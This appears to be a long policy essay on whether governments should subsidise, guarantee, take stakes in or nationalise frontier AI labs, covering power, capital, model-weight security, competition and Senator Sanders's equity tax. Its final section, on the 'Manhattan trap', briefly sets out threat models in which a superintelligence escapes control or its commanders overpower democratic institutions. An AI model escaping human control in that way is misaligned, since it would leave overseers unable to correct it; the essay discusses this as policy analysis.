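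The Commission's findings suggest less urgency than its recommendation. It judged that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, that it and its partners had the advantage in advanced chips, and that China was having "mixed success". Those findings support protecting a lead, which does not necessarily require a crash programme. In 2025 the Commission put its recommendation on the technology race in a classified annex, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Its 2026 report again found a significant gap in computing power, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), and attributed it mainly to American export restrictions, which require no payment to any lab.

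Much also depends on the timetable. Kannegieter (2024) objects that Aschenbrenner's forecast of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If superintelligence is 20 years away, a government can study the problem, write laws and build up its own expertise before it commits trillions. Aschenbrenner replies in advance that a government that waits for certainty will step in at the last moment, when it would have to organise a merged lab and secure it in the middle of a crisis.

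### Power and permits

Two officials who worked on AI in the Biden White House make a more modest case. In *The AI Grand Bargain*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, Buchanan and Collins (2025) argue that the American practice of leaving AI to private companies is reaching its limits, because companies increasingly lack electricity, foreign talent and protection from spies. They do not count money among these limits, since capital markets already fund AI on a scale that once required a government, a development they call wonderful for taxpayers. Buchanan discloses that he advises Anthropic.

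Supporters of government backing cite Anthropic's estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. The United States added almost no net capacity between 2005 and 2020. China now produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in some months it has installed over 90 gigawatts of clean capacity. The capacity figure somewhat overstates China's advantage, since wind and solar plants usually produce well below their maximum, but China is still building faster.

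Companies can't easily make up the lost time by spending more. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes how xAI, facing a long wait for grid power at its data centre in Memphis, rented portable gas generators that cost far more to run. In *Compute in America*, Datta (2025) identifies permitting delays caused by the risk of lawsuits as the main obstacle, and cites a transmission line that took a decade to approve. If the delays persist, companies may build abroad. The Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones* reports that Middle Eastern countries are courting them with cheap power and sovereign wealth.

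These facts support faster permits for any company that wants to build. Buchanan and Collins insist that "companies—not citizens—should pay for the energy build-out", and Datta would give faster permits only to companies that meet security standards. Anthropic has made similar requests for leases on federal land, quicker environmental reviews, and federal help with transmission lines. It also suggests that the government could require utilities to connect projects that are critical for national security, which could lead to favouritism. Where grid capacity is short, connecting one data centre early can delay another, so officials who decide which projects are critical would also decide which lab grows first.

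Buchanan and Collins also want more visas, because 70 percent of the top AI researchers based in the United States between 2010 and 2021 were born abroad. In return for the government's help, companies would show defence and intelligence agencies how to use their models. They would base this arrangement on the nineteenth-century railways, which private companies mostly planned and built while the government organised permits and set safety rules.

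### Capital and the backstop dispute

The case for giving labs public capital is weaker while investors are eager, but those investors could reach a limit. Aschenbrenner expects training clusters that cost a trillion dollars, which few lenders could risk on one company. On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar came close to asking the government to share that risk when she spoke of a "backstop" for OpenAI's loans.

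Friar had a serious financial argument. Nobody knows how long an AI data centre will remain useful before newer chips overtake it, so lenders can't be sure what their collateral will be worth. AFP reported this part of her reasoning in SpaceDaily's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). A guarantee would lower the interest rate, and Friar said it would also "increase the loan to value", the share of a project that borrowing can cover, according to Dataquest's *Does OpenAI thinks the government need to backstop the future?* (2025). If lenders would cover 60 percent without a guarantee and 80 percent with one, a company with $4 billion of its own money could build $20 billion of data centres instead of $10 billion. Its loans would also grow from $6 billion to $16 billion, and taxpayers would be liable for them if the company defaulted.

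Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports that Friar withdrew the suggestion the same evening and wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025) reports that he also said the country had at least five major companies building frontier models and that others would replace any that failed. He said the government would concentrate on permits and power generation. Altman then disowned the idea of a backstop too. On 7 November, officials told Bloomberg that the administration had no plans to consider one.

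Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and on 18 November she wrote to Sacks and another White House official to ask about any plans to support OpenAI with public money. She suspected that, as had happened before, companies would take on so much debt that the government would have to rescue them to protect the economy. The Senate Banking Committee published her letter.

Sacks accepted that AI matters to the country but denied that any one lab does, which is a strong objection to backing a national champion. The objection is weaker if all the labs get into trouble together. They buy similar chips and depend on the same investors, so a general loss of confidence in AI could leave no healthy competitor to take over. A government worried about that could prepare emergency loans on strict terms for every lab, but it would still have no reason to guarantee OpenAI's expansion in a boom.

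OpenAI still wanted public help. Shortly before the dispute, it had submitted a policy document proposing that AI data centres qualify for federal manufacturing incentives, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025). Such incentives are open to the whole industry, though the companies that build the most benefit the most. By June 2026 the president was talking about public shareholdings in the labs, which differed from the kind of support his officials had ruled out.

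### Protecting the secrets

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file gets the model without paying for the research or training. Aschenbrenner warns in *Lock Down the Labs* that a rival could also steal algorithmic secrets, the technical methods behind the next generation of models. He estimates that these secrets could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger, and that some of them could be explained in an hour's conversation.

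He thinks only a government can protect the weights. It can vet employees, threaten leakers with prison, and draw on agencies that know how foreign spies work. One security expert told him that even after a crash effort by private companies, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority. Cutting the risk below 10 percent would take something close to a government project, with data centres cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases.

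*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year on the report and interviewed over 100 specialists, including lab researchers and former intelligence officers. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". The report describes a sequence in which an American lab nears superintelligence and China copies its work, sabotages the lab and gives the copied work to its own national champions.

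Readers can't check most of this, because many of the interviewees are anonymous and the authors have blacked out some passages. The public record shows that the threat is real, but not that it is as large as they think. Buchanan and Collins cite the 2024 US indictment of a Google engineer accused of passing chip designs to China. Harris and Harris cite a theft from Microsoft that gave Chinese hackers access to cloud data. Neither case shows that China holds the weights of a leading American model.

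The economic part of the argument doesn't depend on those claims. Suppose, as Aschenbrenner does, that strong security slows research by 10 percent. A lab that adopts it alone loses ground to its domestic competitors, while the country keeps secrets it would otherwise lose. So every lab can want all the labs to be secure and still neglect its own security. A law that binds all the labs would solve that problem, and the government could add vetting, intelligence about attacks and help with testing defences. It could also pay part of the cost. But it would have to protect every lab near the frontier, because a thief could steal what it needed from any one left unprotected.

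The espionage argument also affects when a government should pay for speed. Harris and Harris write that until the labs are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". As in the RAND example, speed is worth less to a state whose rival can copy what it builds, so a subsidy paid before the labs are secure could also advance the rival's research.

It is less clear that a government could deliver the security in time. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a forum post, puts most labs at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale and estimates that level 5, enough to stop the most capable states, could take five years of research. At that pace, a project begun when Aschenbrenner published would finish in 2029, after the date at which he thinks AGI is plausible. According to RAND, algorithmic insights are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across documents, conversations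 and people's heads. Governments are vulnerable to espionage too, and Aschenbrenner's own list of successful cases includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the American government.

### Benefits that a company cannot keep

Economists call a benefit that reaches people other than the investor a spillover. Suppose a piece of research costs a lab $1 billion, earns it $900 million and is worth $600 million to other companies. The lab won't do it, though the country would gain $500 million. A grant of a little over $100 million would make the research profitable for the lab. Buchanan and Collins point to radar, satellites and the internet as products of cooperation between companies and the state. Aschenbrenner notes that Boeing used what it learned from building military bombers to make the 707 airliner.

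This supports grants, shared data and computing time for research that others can use. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is an example. According to the Atlantic Council, it aims to build an AI platform that uses scientific data to speed up discovery through the Department of Energy's national laboratories. A leading lab is a weaker candidate for such grants because the top labs now publish little of their best work. The espionage argument also counts against funding widely shared research, since research that spreads easily to American start-ups spreads easily to China.

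One spillover does favour the leading lab. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would let the United States delay development by six months to fix a safety problem, while a two-month lead would leave no time for that. The whole country would benefit from this extra time, but the lab could not charge for it. A government could therefore have reason to pay the leading lab to get further ahead, if the lab agreed in advance to use part of the lead for safety work. But a pause by one lab achieves little if a domestic competitor three months behind keeps going. Aschenbrenner therefore concludes that the Western labs would have to coordinate, which is one reason he wants them in a single project.

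### A rival with state money

Chinese labs can draw on public funds that their American competitors lack. The Alexander Hamilton Society cites a Chinese investment fund of one trillion yuan, or $138 billion, set up in 2025 with a twenty-year commitment to advanced technologies including AI. The Institute for Progress cites a $140 billion commitment by the state-owned Bank of China. Harris and Harris mention roughly $250 billion, adjusted for China's lower prices. These sums may overlap, because one trillion yuan comes to roughly $250 billion after that adjustment.

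The best argument from such figures is that a state can keep paying for decades, whereas private investors can leave when profits disappoint. The Commission found that China's efforts had given its companies a clear advantage in batteries and electric cars, although it judged the overall results of state support to be mixed. If American investors lost interest in AI while China kept spending, the United States could lose its lead because of a fall in share prices. This is the strongest argument for direct public funding, such as loan guarantees, grants or share purchases. It could also favour backing a single company if the rival concentrates its money on one.

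The Chinese fund does not show that American labs are short of money today. Spread evenly over twenty years, it comes to about $7 billion a year, while OpenAI's eight-year, $1.4 trillion plan averages $175 billion a year. OpenAI may spend less than it plans, and China also supports AI in other ways. Still, an American government that matched the fund dollar for dollar would add only about 4 percent to what OpenAI already hoped to spend.

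### States that want independence

Most countries can't expect to lead in AI, and many of those that support domestic developers do so to avoid depending on foreign companies that could raise prices, withdraw a product or obey an order from their own government to cut customers off. Buchanan and Collins make the same argument for America, warning that if American companies trained their models in the Gulf, an unhappy host could punish Washington "with the flick of a switch". India or France could raise the same concern about relying on data centres in Virginia.

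A state that wants independence needs a model good enough to keep hospitals, ministries and armed forces working if foreign supply stops, even if it isn't the best in the world. If maintaining a domestic alternative costs $2 billion a year more than buying abroad, and a cut-off would cost $40 billion, the alternative is worth having when the chance of a cut-off is above 5 percent a year. This calculation depends on how reliable the supplier is, so news that the United States has restricted exports is more important than news that it has doubled its investment.

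Support usually takes the form of computing power and government contracts, as in India's help for Sarvam. A lab well behind OpenAI or Anthropic may still be the right choice, because its value lies in being under domestic law. Smaller countries may have only one or two serious candidates, so support for the sector can easily become support for a single company.

Complete independence in AI is out of reach. A contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* calls it "kind of a crazy objective", since even the United States relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips. An Indian lab that trains on American chips may not need OpenAI, but it still depends on the US government. The same contributor advises European leaders to use the parts of the supply chain they control to bargain for access to models. That advice suits the Netherlands better than countries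 that control no essential part of the supply chain. Those countries can keep copies of open-weight models, which no supplier can take back, but they would still need chips to run them and newer models to replace them.

A country might instead join a coalition led by the United States. Aschenbrenner would bring close allies into the project and offer other states a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up building superintelligence themselves. Fedasiuk, in *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, also favours a coalition but warns of a backlash if Washington treats its partners "as vassals rather than stakeholders". A government that fears dependence would want a say in how the project is run and a guarantee of access that a later American president couldn't easily revoke.

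China makes the independence argument too. The Commission reports that Beijing is investing partly to become self-sufficient in technologies that foreigners could deny it, and Chinese leaders describe American policy as containment. China could therefore be spending on chips and models to win or to avoid being cut off. American export controls give it more reason to seek self-sufficiency.

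## Two cases against a publicly funded private champion

A person can accept the whole national-security argument and still oppose giving public money to a company that stays private. Free-market critics fear that support would damage the competition that put American labs ahead, so they want the government to stay out or to keep the market open to newcomers. Supporters of public ownership want the state to own what it pays for, because they worry that taxpayers would otherwise carry the risk while shareholders kept the profit.

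### Who can build a frontier model

Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, argued against nationalisation in a March 2026 column for The Free Press. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises his argument as one about what different organisations can do. The Manhattan Project succeeded under central control, but private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state has a far larger role in the economy. Top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and governments have a poor record with large, advanced software projects. Cowen concludes that nationalisation would ruin the companies driving progress and hand the lead to a competitor.

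This is a stronger objection to Aschenbrenner's merged national project than to a subsidy, because a loan guarantee doesn't change a lab's engineers, their pay or their managers. Cowen also accepts that the government will buy from the labs, and in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026) he asks for "a prudent technocratic approach to military procurement". But he thinks the biggest risk is that the government with the best AI "becomes the bad guy itself", and he cites the Vietnam War as a reminder that the United States is not always a force for good. A closer partnership between the state and a lab would increase that risk, whoever owned the shares.

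The evidence about software is less clear than Cowen's argument requires. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt University paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, blames the failed launch of the Affordable Care Act website on contracting out, which had left agencies short of staff who understood technology. Someone who distrusts government could cite the same launch as proof that officials can't run software projects. Both readings fit, because officials managed the project and contractors built it. Private companies have succeeded with AI, but no Western government has paid for a lab of its own on a comparable scale, so nobody knows how one would perform.

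### Competition and regulatory capture

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues more broadly that a market is a way of finding out which ideas work, and points out that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago. An official choosing a national champion in 2020 could not have picked Anthropic, for example, because it did not exist yet, but by April 2026 its revenue had overtaken OpenAI's. If the officials who heard Altman's pitch in 2017 had funded OpenAI, Anthropic's founders would later have had to compete with a former employer backed by public money.

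R Street also warns of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. Capture can happen without bribery. The economist Alfred Kahn explained in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance depends on the existing companies to deliver it, and so comes to "identify the interest of the public with that of the existing companies". In the late 1970s President Carter asked Kahn to help reform the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the board was so captured that only abolishing it would help passengers, and he worked with Congress to dismantle it.

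Public money for a lab could work in the same way. Suppose the government guarantees $20 billion of one lab's loans, and safety officials then find a flaw that justifies delaying the lab's next model by six months. The delay might cause the lab to miss its payments, leaving the Treasury with the debt. Even honest officials would have a reason to settle for a shorter delay, and to be slow in granting a permit to a newcomer that might take the lab's customers.

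A company protected in this way may also innovate less. Suppose an established lab makes $10 billion a year from its current model. A new design would replace that model and make $12 billion a year, but developing it would cost the equivalent of $3 billion a year. The lab would gain only $2 billion for its $3 billion, so it doesn't build the new design. Economists call this reluctance the replacement effect. A newcomer has no old product to lose and would gain the full $12 billion, so it goes ahead. If the established lab expects that, it builds the design itself to avoid losing its $10 billion. Support that keeps newcomers out removes this pressure to innovate. A lab that expects a rescue also has less reason to drop failing projects.

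One argument for a champion is that training a leading model costs more than most newcomers can raise, while a large company can spread the cost over more customers. Sitaraman and Pascal also quote a security analyst who sees no evidence that monopolies have held back American innovation, and they report the popular example of Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T. They answer that AT&T was heavily regulated, with public-service duties and controlled prices, and that its regulated profits paid for the research. That is a fair answer to people who want champions without rules. But AT&T still innovated for decades while protected, so the general claim that protection prevents innovation is too strong.

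Glickman, Kak and Myers West reach a more cautious conclusion for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies. They argue that talk of an arms race makes any limit on corporate power look unpatriotic, and that promoting national monopolies "does not necessarily lead to national competitiveness". This means only that favouring a company does not guarantee success, and they object to unconditional support. A government would still want to check the record of earlier programmes to see how often such support has worked and on what terms.

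R Street goes further and treats even a small public shareholding as "soft" nationalisation. Its reasoning is most convincing against support for a single company. It has little force against faster permits for everyone, and R Street itself prefers general rules and broad taxes. R Street credits the internet's success to entrepreneurs who were free to experiment, whereas Sitaraman and Pascal, following the economist Mariana Mazzucato, credit government research with many of America's technological breakthroughs. Both are right in the case of the internet, because the state paid for the early research and many companies then competed to use it. The internet is therefore a precedent for open research funding but not for a national champion.

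### The Atomic Energy Commission

Nuclear energy is the closest American precedent for state control of a dangerous new technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories. The government owned all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), and private companies could not own reactors.

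In 1954 Congress let companies build and own reactors under licence. It also gave the Atomic Energy Commission the conflicting jobs of promoting the nuclear industry and regulating its safety. Critics came to think that promoting the industry made the Commission a weaker regulator. In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. A government that funded a leading lab and also judged whether its models were safe would be combining promotion and regulation again.

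Free-market critics can add that a commercial industry developed only after Congress loosened the monopoly. But companies were reluctant to build reactors even then, partly because an accident could have bankrupted them. In 1957 Congress capped their liability and promised public money towards claims, so the public still carried part of the risk after ownership became private. Supporters of public ownership can point out that the Commission kept nuclear weapons production under civilian authority.

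The comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission is weakest on starting conditions. In 1946 the state already owned almost everything that mattered, because it had paid for it during the war. Today companies own the AI chips and models and employ the engineers. A government that wanted a similar commission for AI would have to buy or seize the chips and models, or build its own.

### Building a public alternative

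Sitaraman and Pascal would build. They want the government to own and run data centres, organise public data, train its own models and hire the people to do it, alongside the private companies. They would also regulate those companies like public utilities, mainly with two kinds of rule:

- Structural separation stops the owner of essential infrastructure from competing with its own customers. American law once banned railways from owning companies whose goods, such as coal, they carried. In AI, it could stop a cloud provider from also developing models.
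- Nondiscrimination rules make a provider serve all customers on equal terms, so a cloud company could not overcharge a start-up that competed with one of its partners.

Their main security argument is about dependence. They cite reports that Elon Musk withheld his Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack, and they don't think one person should be able to overrule government policy in a war. A similar conflict arose in 2026 when, according to TBPN Digest, Anthropic and the Department of Defense fell out over whether to ban Anthropic's model Claude from government work. Intelligence officials were already using Claude to interpret data and help plan operations.

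A public team could also strengthen the government's position in negotiations. Suppose the government can't do without a service that costs a lab $50 million to provide. As the only supplier, the lab might charge $100 million. If a public team could do the work for $70 million, the lab could not charge much more than that, and the government would save about $30 million without using the team. The saving would still have to cover the cost of keeping the team ready.

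The proposal's main weakness is its scale. Sitaraman and Pascal describe three existing federal programmes and find all of them small and partly dependent on private technology. The president's budget requested $455 million for one of them, an Energy Department initiative called FASST, which is about a quarter of 1 percent of what OpenAI planned to spend in an average year. A modest public model could still help a ministry or a hospital, and it would give the government a fallback. But Sitaraman and Pascal also want public employees to build frontier models for safety research, which would need a budget closer to a leading lab's.

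They argue that the government should be the first to encounter any superintelligence, because it could keep such a system in a classified facility and has no commercial reason to release it early. They also say the government is generally good at guarding dangerous materials and secrets, although spies have stolen millions of its security-clearance files. They admit that federal agencies have spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. R Street would not trust such safeguards, since it expects any government involved in AI companies to use that involvement against unpopular opinions.

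### Nationalising labs that fail

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) goes further. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan E. Sanders, a data scientist (not the senator), doubt that the labs will ever make lasting profits. A new model is expensive and loses its value within months, and competitors give away models only a few months behind. If investors give up on the two companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over both and divide each in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, and the data centres would sell computing power at regulated prices, like a public utility.

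They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs, though none of these competes with OpenAI at the frontier. They also think a public owner could end the duplicated training runs that companies use to try to impress investors. That would save money and electricity but also remove the competition that R Street credits for the American lead.

The plan depends on keeping the staff. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave, and many probably would. The government might then own an organisation that had lost much of its value. But Cowen's objection about salaries is strongest in a boom. In the crash that Schneier and Sanders imagine, fewer private labs would be making better offers, although Google and Meta have other businesses and could keep hiring. The government could also reduce the problem by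 hiring contractors to run the laboratories, because contractors' employees are not civil servants. It already does this at most of the Energy Department's national labs.

Their premises also raise the question of whether the takeover would be worth it. If free models are nearly as good, a government could use those and pay only for the computers. Schneier and Sanders answer that the engineers and the organisation have a public value that share prices may not reflect. That is plausible, but it makes the loss of staff more serious.

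A promise to rescue the labs if they fail could also encourage them to borrow recklessly. Lenders who expected the state to repay them would offer cheaper loans, much as they would under a formal guarantee. Schneier and Sanders reject a "golden parachute" for executives and investors. To avoid an unspoken guarantee, the government would also have to make lenders take losses.

### Who pays, who bears the losses and who votes

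Some proposals would leave the labs private but give the public part of the stock. Suppose a lab worth $90 billion needs another $10 billion for a data centre. The government can give it the money, or it can buy $10 billion of new shares. With the extra cash the lab is worth $100 billion, so the new shares make up 10 percent of it. Alternatively, the existing owners might give the government 10 percent for nothing, in which case the lab gets no cash and is still worth $90 billion. Leaving taxes aside, the results for the government are as follows.

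| | What the government pays | Result if the lab's value doubles | Result if the lab fails | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $10 billion | $10 billion spent, no shares | Loses $10 billion | None |
| Purchased shares | $10 billion | Gains $10 billion | Loses $10 billion | Up to 10 percent |
| Donated shares | Nothing | Gains $18 billion | Loses nothing it paid | Up to 10 percent |

Buying shares costs the public as much as a grant if the lab fails, but brings a return if it succeeds. Donated shares cost the public nothing at the start, because the existing owners give them up and their holding falls from $90 billion to $81 billion, but they don't help fund the data centre.

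The government's stake in Intel shows how similar a grant and a share purchase can be. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a July 2026 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, the economic writer Sebastian Mallaby explains that the government bought its Intel shares with money left over from the CHIPS Act, a Biden-era law that funded grants to chip makers. The public got stock in exchange for cash that Intel might otherwise have received as a grant. Trump later said that the stake had made about "$60 billion" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By that figure, the public did far better than it would have from a grant. But the gain is unrealized until the government sells, and one successful investment doesn't show that officials can pick winners.

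A government's say in a company doesn't always match the size of its stake. The U.S. government's stake of almost 10 percent in Intel came without a board seat, while its "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto certain decisions. According to R Street, the administration has already used that share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The plant's workers may welcome the decision, but steel buyers and shareholders pay for it. A government with similar powers over a lab could press it to keep a data centre in a particular state, or to change what its models say about politics.

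### Senator Sanders's half and OpenAI's 5 percent

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would require large AI companies to hand over shares instead of relying on donations. A one-time tax, payable in stock, would give the public half of each company. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports that the tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, including data-centre operators. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate their AI operations within 90 days.

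The bill is as much about control as money. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders says the government would get voting shares and equal representation on each board. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, would hold the votes. With half the votes, it could block any decision but not force one through. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, so the bill was not meant as a response to Chinese investment, and it would give the labs no new money.

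Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual payment from the fund would come to more than $1,000 for each American. It adds that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the government. The government would indeed lose no money it had spent, since it would have paid nothing for the shares. But if the shares halved in value, the payment would fall to about $500, which would hurt people who had come to rely on it. Labs that lose money also can't pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make its payments, which would gradually reduce its votes.

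Critics quoted by The Center Square say that the tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad. Because the tax takes shares rather than cash, it would leave a lab's cash unchanged but make it harder to raise more. The bill calls the tax a one-time measure, but a later Congress could impose another. An investor who feared a one in five chance of a second 50 percent tax would expect to lose 10 percent of any new investment, and would pay less for the shares.

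Sanders and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also disagree about whether the public has a right to the shares. Sanders compares his fund with those of Norway and Alaska, which save oil revenue. DeHaven replies that those governments already owned or controlled the oil. Sanders argues that the public has a claim because the labs trained their models on people's writing and art, mostly without permission or payment. That is a good reason for some compensation, but not for setting it at half or giving it to the Treasury instead of the writers and artists.

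OpenAI's reported offer of 5 percent is much smaller. According to CoinGape, the company was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn, which would make the stake worth $70 billion. Altman says he wants Americans to share in AI's gains. Mallaby mentions other possible motives, including winning over the public, pleasing Trump and securing government contracts. His co-host, Rebecca Patterson, thinks OpenAI has plenty of access to capital, but Mallaby stresses that it is losing money. If he is right to worry, a government with its own money at stake could be valuable to OpenAI in a crisis.

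The senator's bill helps quantify Kalash's point that giving up a small stake may cost a lab less than harsher measures would. A 10 percent chance of a tax that takes half the company costs shareholders 5 percent of its value on average. Giving away 5 percent would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the tax by a little more than ten percentage points. The public would then get a much smaller share than Sanders wants, and perhaps no voting rights.

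Fortune (2026) argues that a government stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year is "a bailout in a blazer". This objection applies if the government buys the shares, which gives the company cash, but not if the company donates them.

### What became of the talks

Trump's interest in shareholdings had led to no announced stake in OpenAI or Anthropic by late November 2026, as far as the public record shows. In June, the Miami Herald reported that it was unclear how the government would acquire shares or how many shares companies might hand over. OpenAI reportedly made its offer in July, while Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. In a 28 September interview with TIME, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading labs, according to Stan. He said "I might" about taking shares in them but gave no terms.

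By November Trump was talking about Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that the labs use. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that he thought it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of the company. The White House said that people should take the idea seriously, according to NDTV Profit's *'Should Take Seriously'*. Trump himself worried that a stake might expose the government to accusations of insider trading. He had reason to, since officials decide which chips Nvidia may sell to China and could know about a decision before other investors.

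Sanders's bill had made no visible progress either. In June, Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to become law under the Republicans. The Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, but Trump can still veto their bills. DeHaven expects the new Congress to investigate the existing shareholdings, which could make officials more cautious about adding to them.

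### When the shareholder is also the regulator

DeHaven shares Kalash's doubt that a government can be shareholder, customer and regulator at once, and fears it would favour companies it partly owned over their competitors. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) adds that a stake gives the government a financial reason to help the companies grow.

The government's conflict of interest grows with its stake. If OpenAI is worth $1.4 trillion and a safety rule would cut that by 10 percent, a government with 5 percent of the shares would lose $7 billion on paper, and one with half would lose $70 billion. Sanders wants the public to have enough votes to protect itself, but the shares that carry those votes would also increase the government's losses from such a rule.

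The government already has some interest in OpenAI's profits, whether or not it owns shares, because it taxes corporate profits at a federal rate of 21 percent. Unlike shares in OpenAI, the tax also gives the government an interest in the profits of OpenAI's competitors. Altman's plan for all the leading companies to give the same percentage would remove much of the reason to prefer one of them to another. But the government would still have a reason to protect them all from a start-up in which it owned nothing.

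Supporters of government stakes in companies can reply that the United States already has many. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute and lists chip makers and mining companies among the businesses. It adds that earlier administrations also took stakes, most famously in hundreds of banks during the 2008 financial crisis. Congress authorised those investments but has not approved Trump's.

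The precedents show that the government can own shares in private companies without taking them over, but not that it can do so while treating their competitors fairly. The Illinois steel plant suggests that officials will use whatever powers they have. Intel also isn't much of a model for a leading lab. It was struggling when the government invested, so the case for helping it was closer to the case for a rescue than for backing a champion.

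Refusing to buy shares would not keep politics out of the industry either. Mint reported that Nvidia's board reversed its decision to replace its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November, allegedly after intense White House lobbying. The government did not own a stake in Nvidia at the time.

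## The case for restraint instead of matching

A state that fully owned its leading lab could still race a rival, and some writers think racing would be a mistake even for a purely selfish state. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept what Aschenbrenner and others say about the power of superintelligence, but argue that this power is a reason not to race for it.

### The Manhattan trap

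The argument for racing needs two assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a military advantage large enough to defeat a nuclear power without suffering nuclear retaliation. The other is that states know this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman think three dangers follow.

The first danger is war. If an American project would soon make China's nuclear weapons useless, Chinese leaders would have reason to stop it in time. They might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, and hope that the United States would not answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out:

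- China might not realise what is at stake. But then it would not be racing either, and the United States would have no reason to race.
- The United States might hide the project. But its power use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away.
- China might hold its fire because it thought it could still win. But that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

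Better security could stop Chinese spies from copying the American work and erasing the lead, but it would also make an attack look more attractive to China.

The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat any army would be the worst one to lose control of. Gaining such a large advantage would also probably require AI to improve very quickly, since slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Engineers might then have only weeks to replace safety methods that had worked on weaker models.

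The third danger is that whoever commanded the system could overpower Congress, the courts and the rest of the army as easily as they could a foreign enemy. A project meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end it in the United States. A secret, hurried project would also leave little time to design safeguards.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a coordination game, and they give a state these payoffs:

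| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State shows restraint** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that a treaty could work even if the checks on compliance were far from perfect.

That result depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for falling behind. This value makes falling behind only slightly worse than a mutual race, although the argument assumes that the loser would be at the winner's mercy. If falling behind is worth −100 instead, the state should hold back only if it is about 93 percent sure that its rival will too. If a mutual race is also worth −100, because it would probably end in war or loss of control, even a small chance that the rival will hold back is enough to justify restraint. Supporters of restraint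 and supporters of matching therefore disagree less about whether a race is dangerous than about whether falling behind is much worse than a mutual race.

In another of the paper's examples, a frightened state could still choose to race. The United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse the decision. So the three dangers are a good reason to want an agreement, but they don't show that a state should hold back without one.

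The predicted attack is also uncertain. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) but did not do so. Still, a few Chinese bombs could not have disarmed the United States, and a state that expected to lose its whole deterrent might take greater risks.

Most of the argument on both sides assumes that the leading AI system would give whoever controls it decisive power. If it would not, rivals could keep rough military parity, so they would have less to fear from losing the race and less reason to attack. The people in charge of the system would also find it harder to seize power at home. An AI could still escape control and do great damage. A state might also gain more by spreading AI through its economy than by reaching the frontier first, which is a reason to fund worker training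 and adoption rather than a leading lab's next model.

If Beijing expects AI to disarm China, an American programme could provoke an attack, even if Beijing is wrong and Washington regards AI as an ordinary technology.

### Would the lead be decisive?

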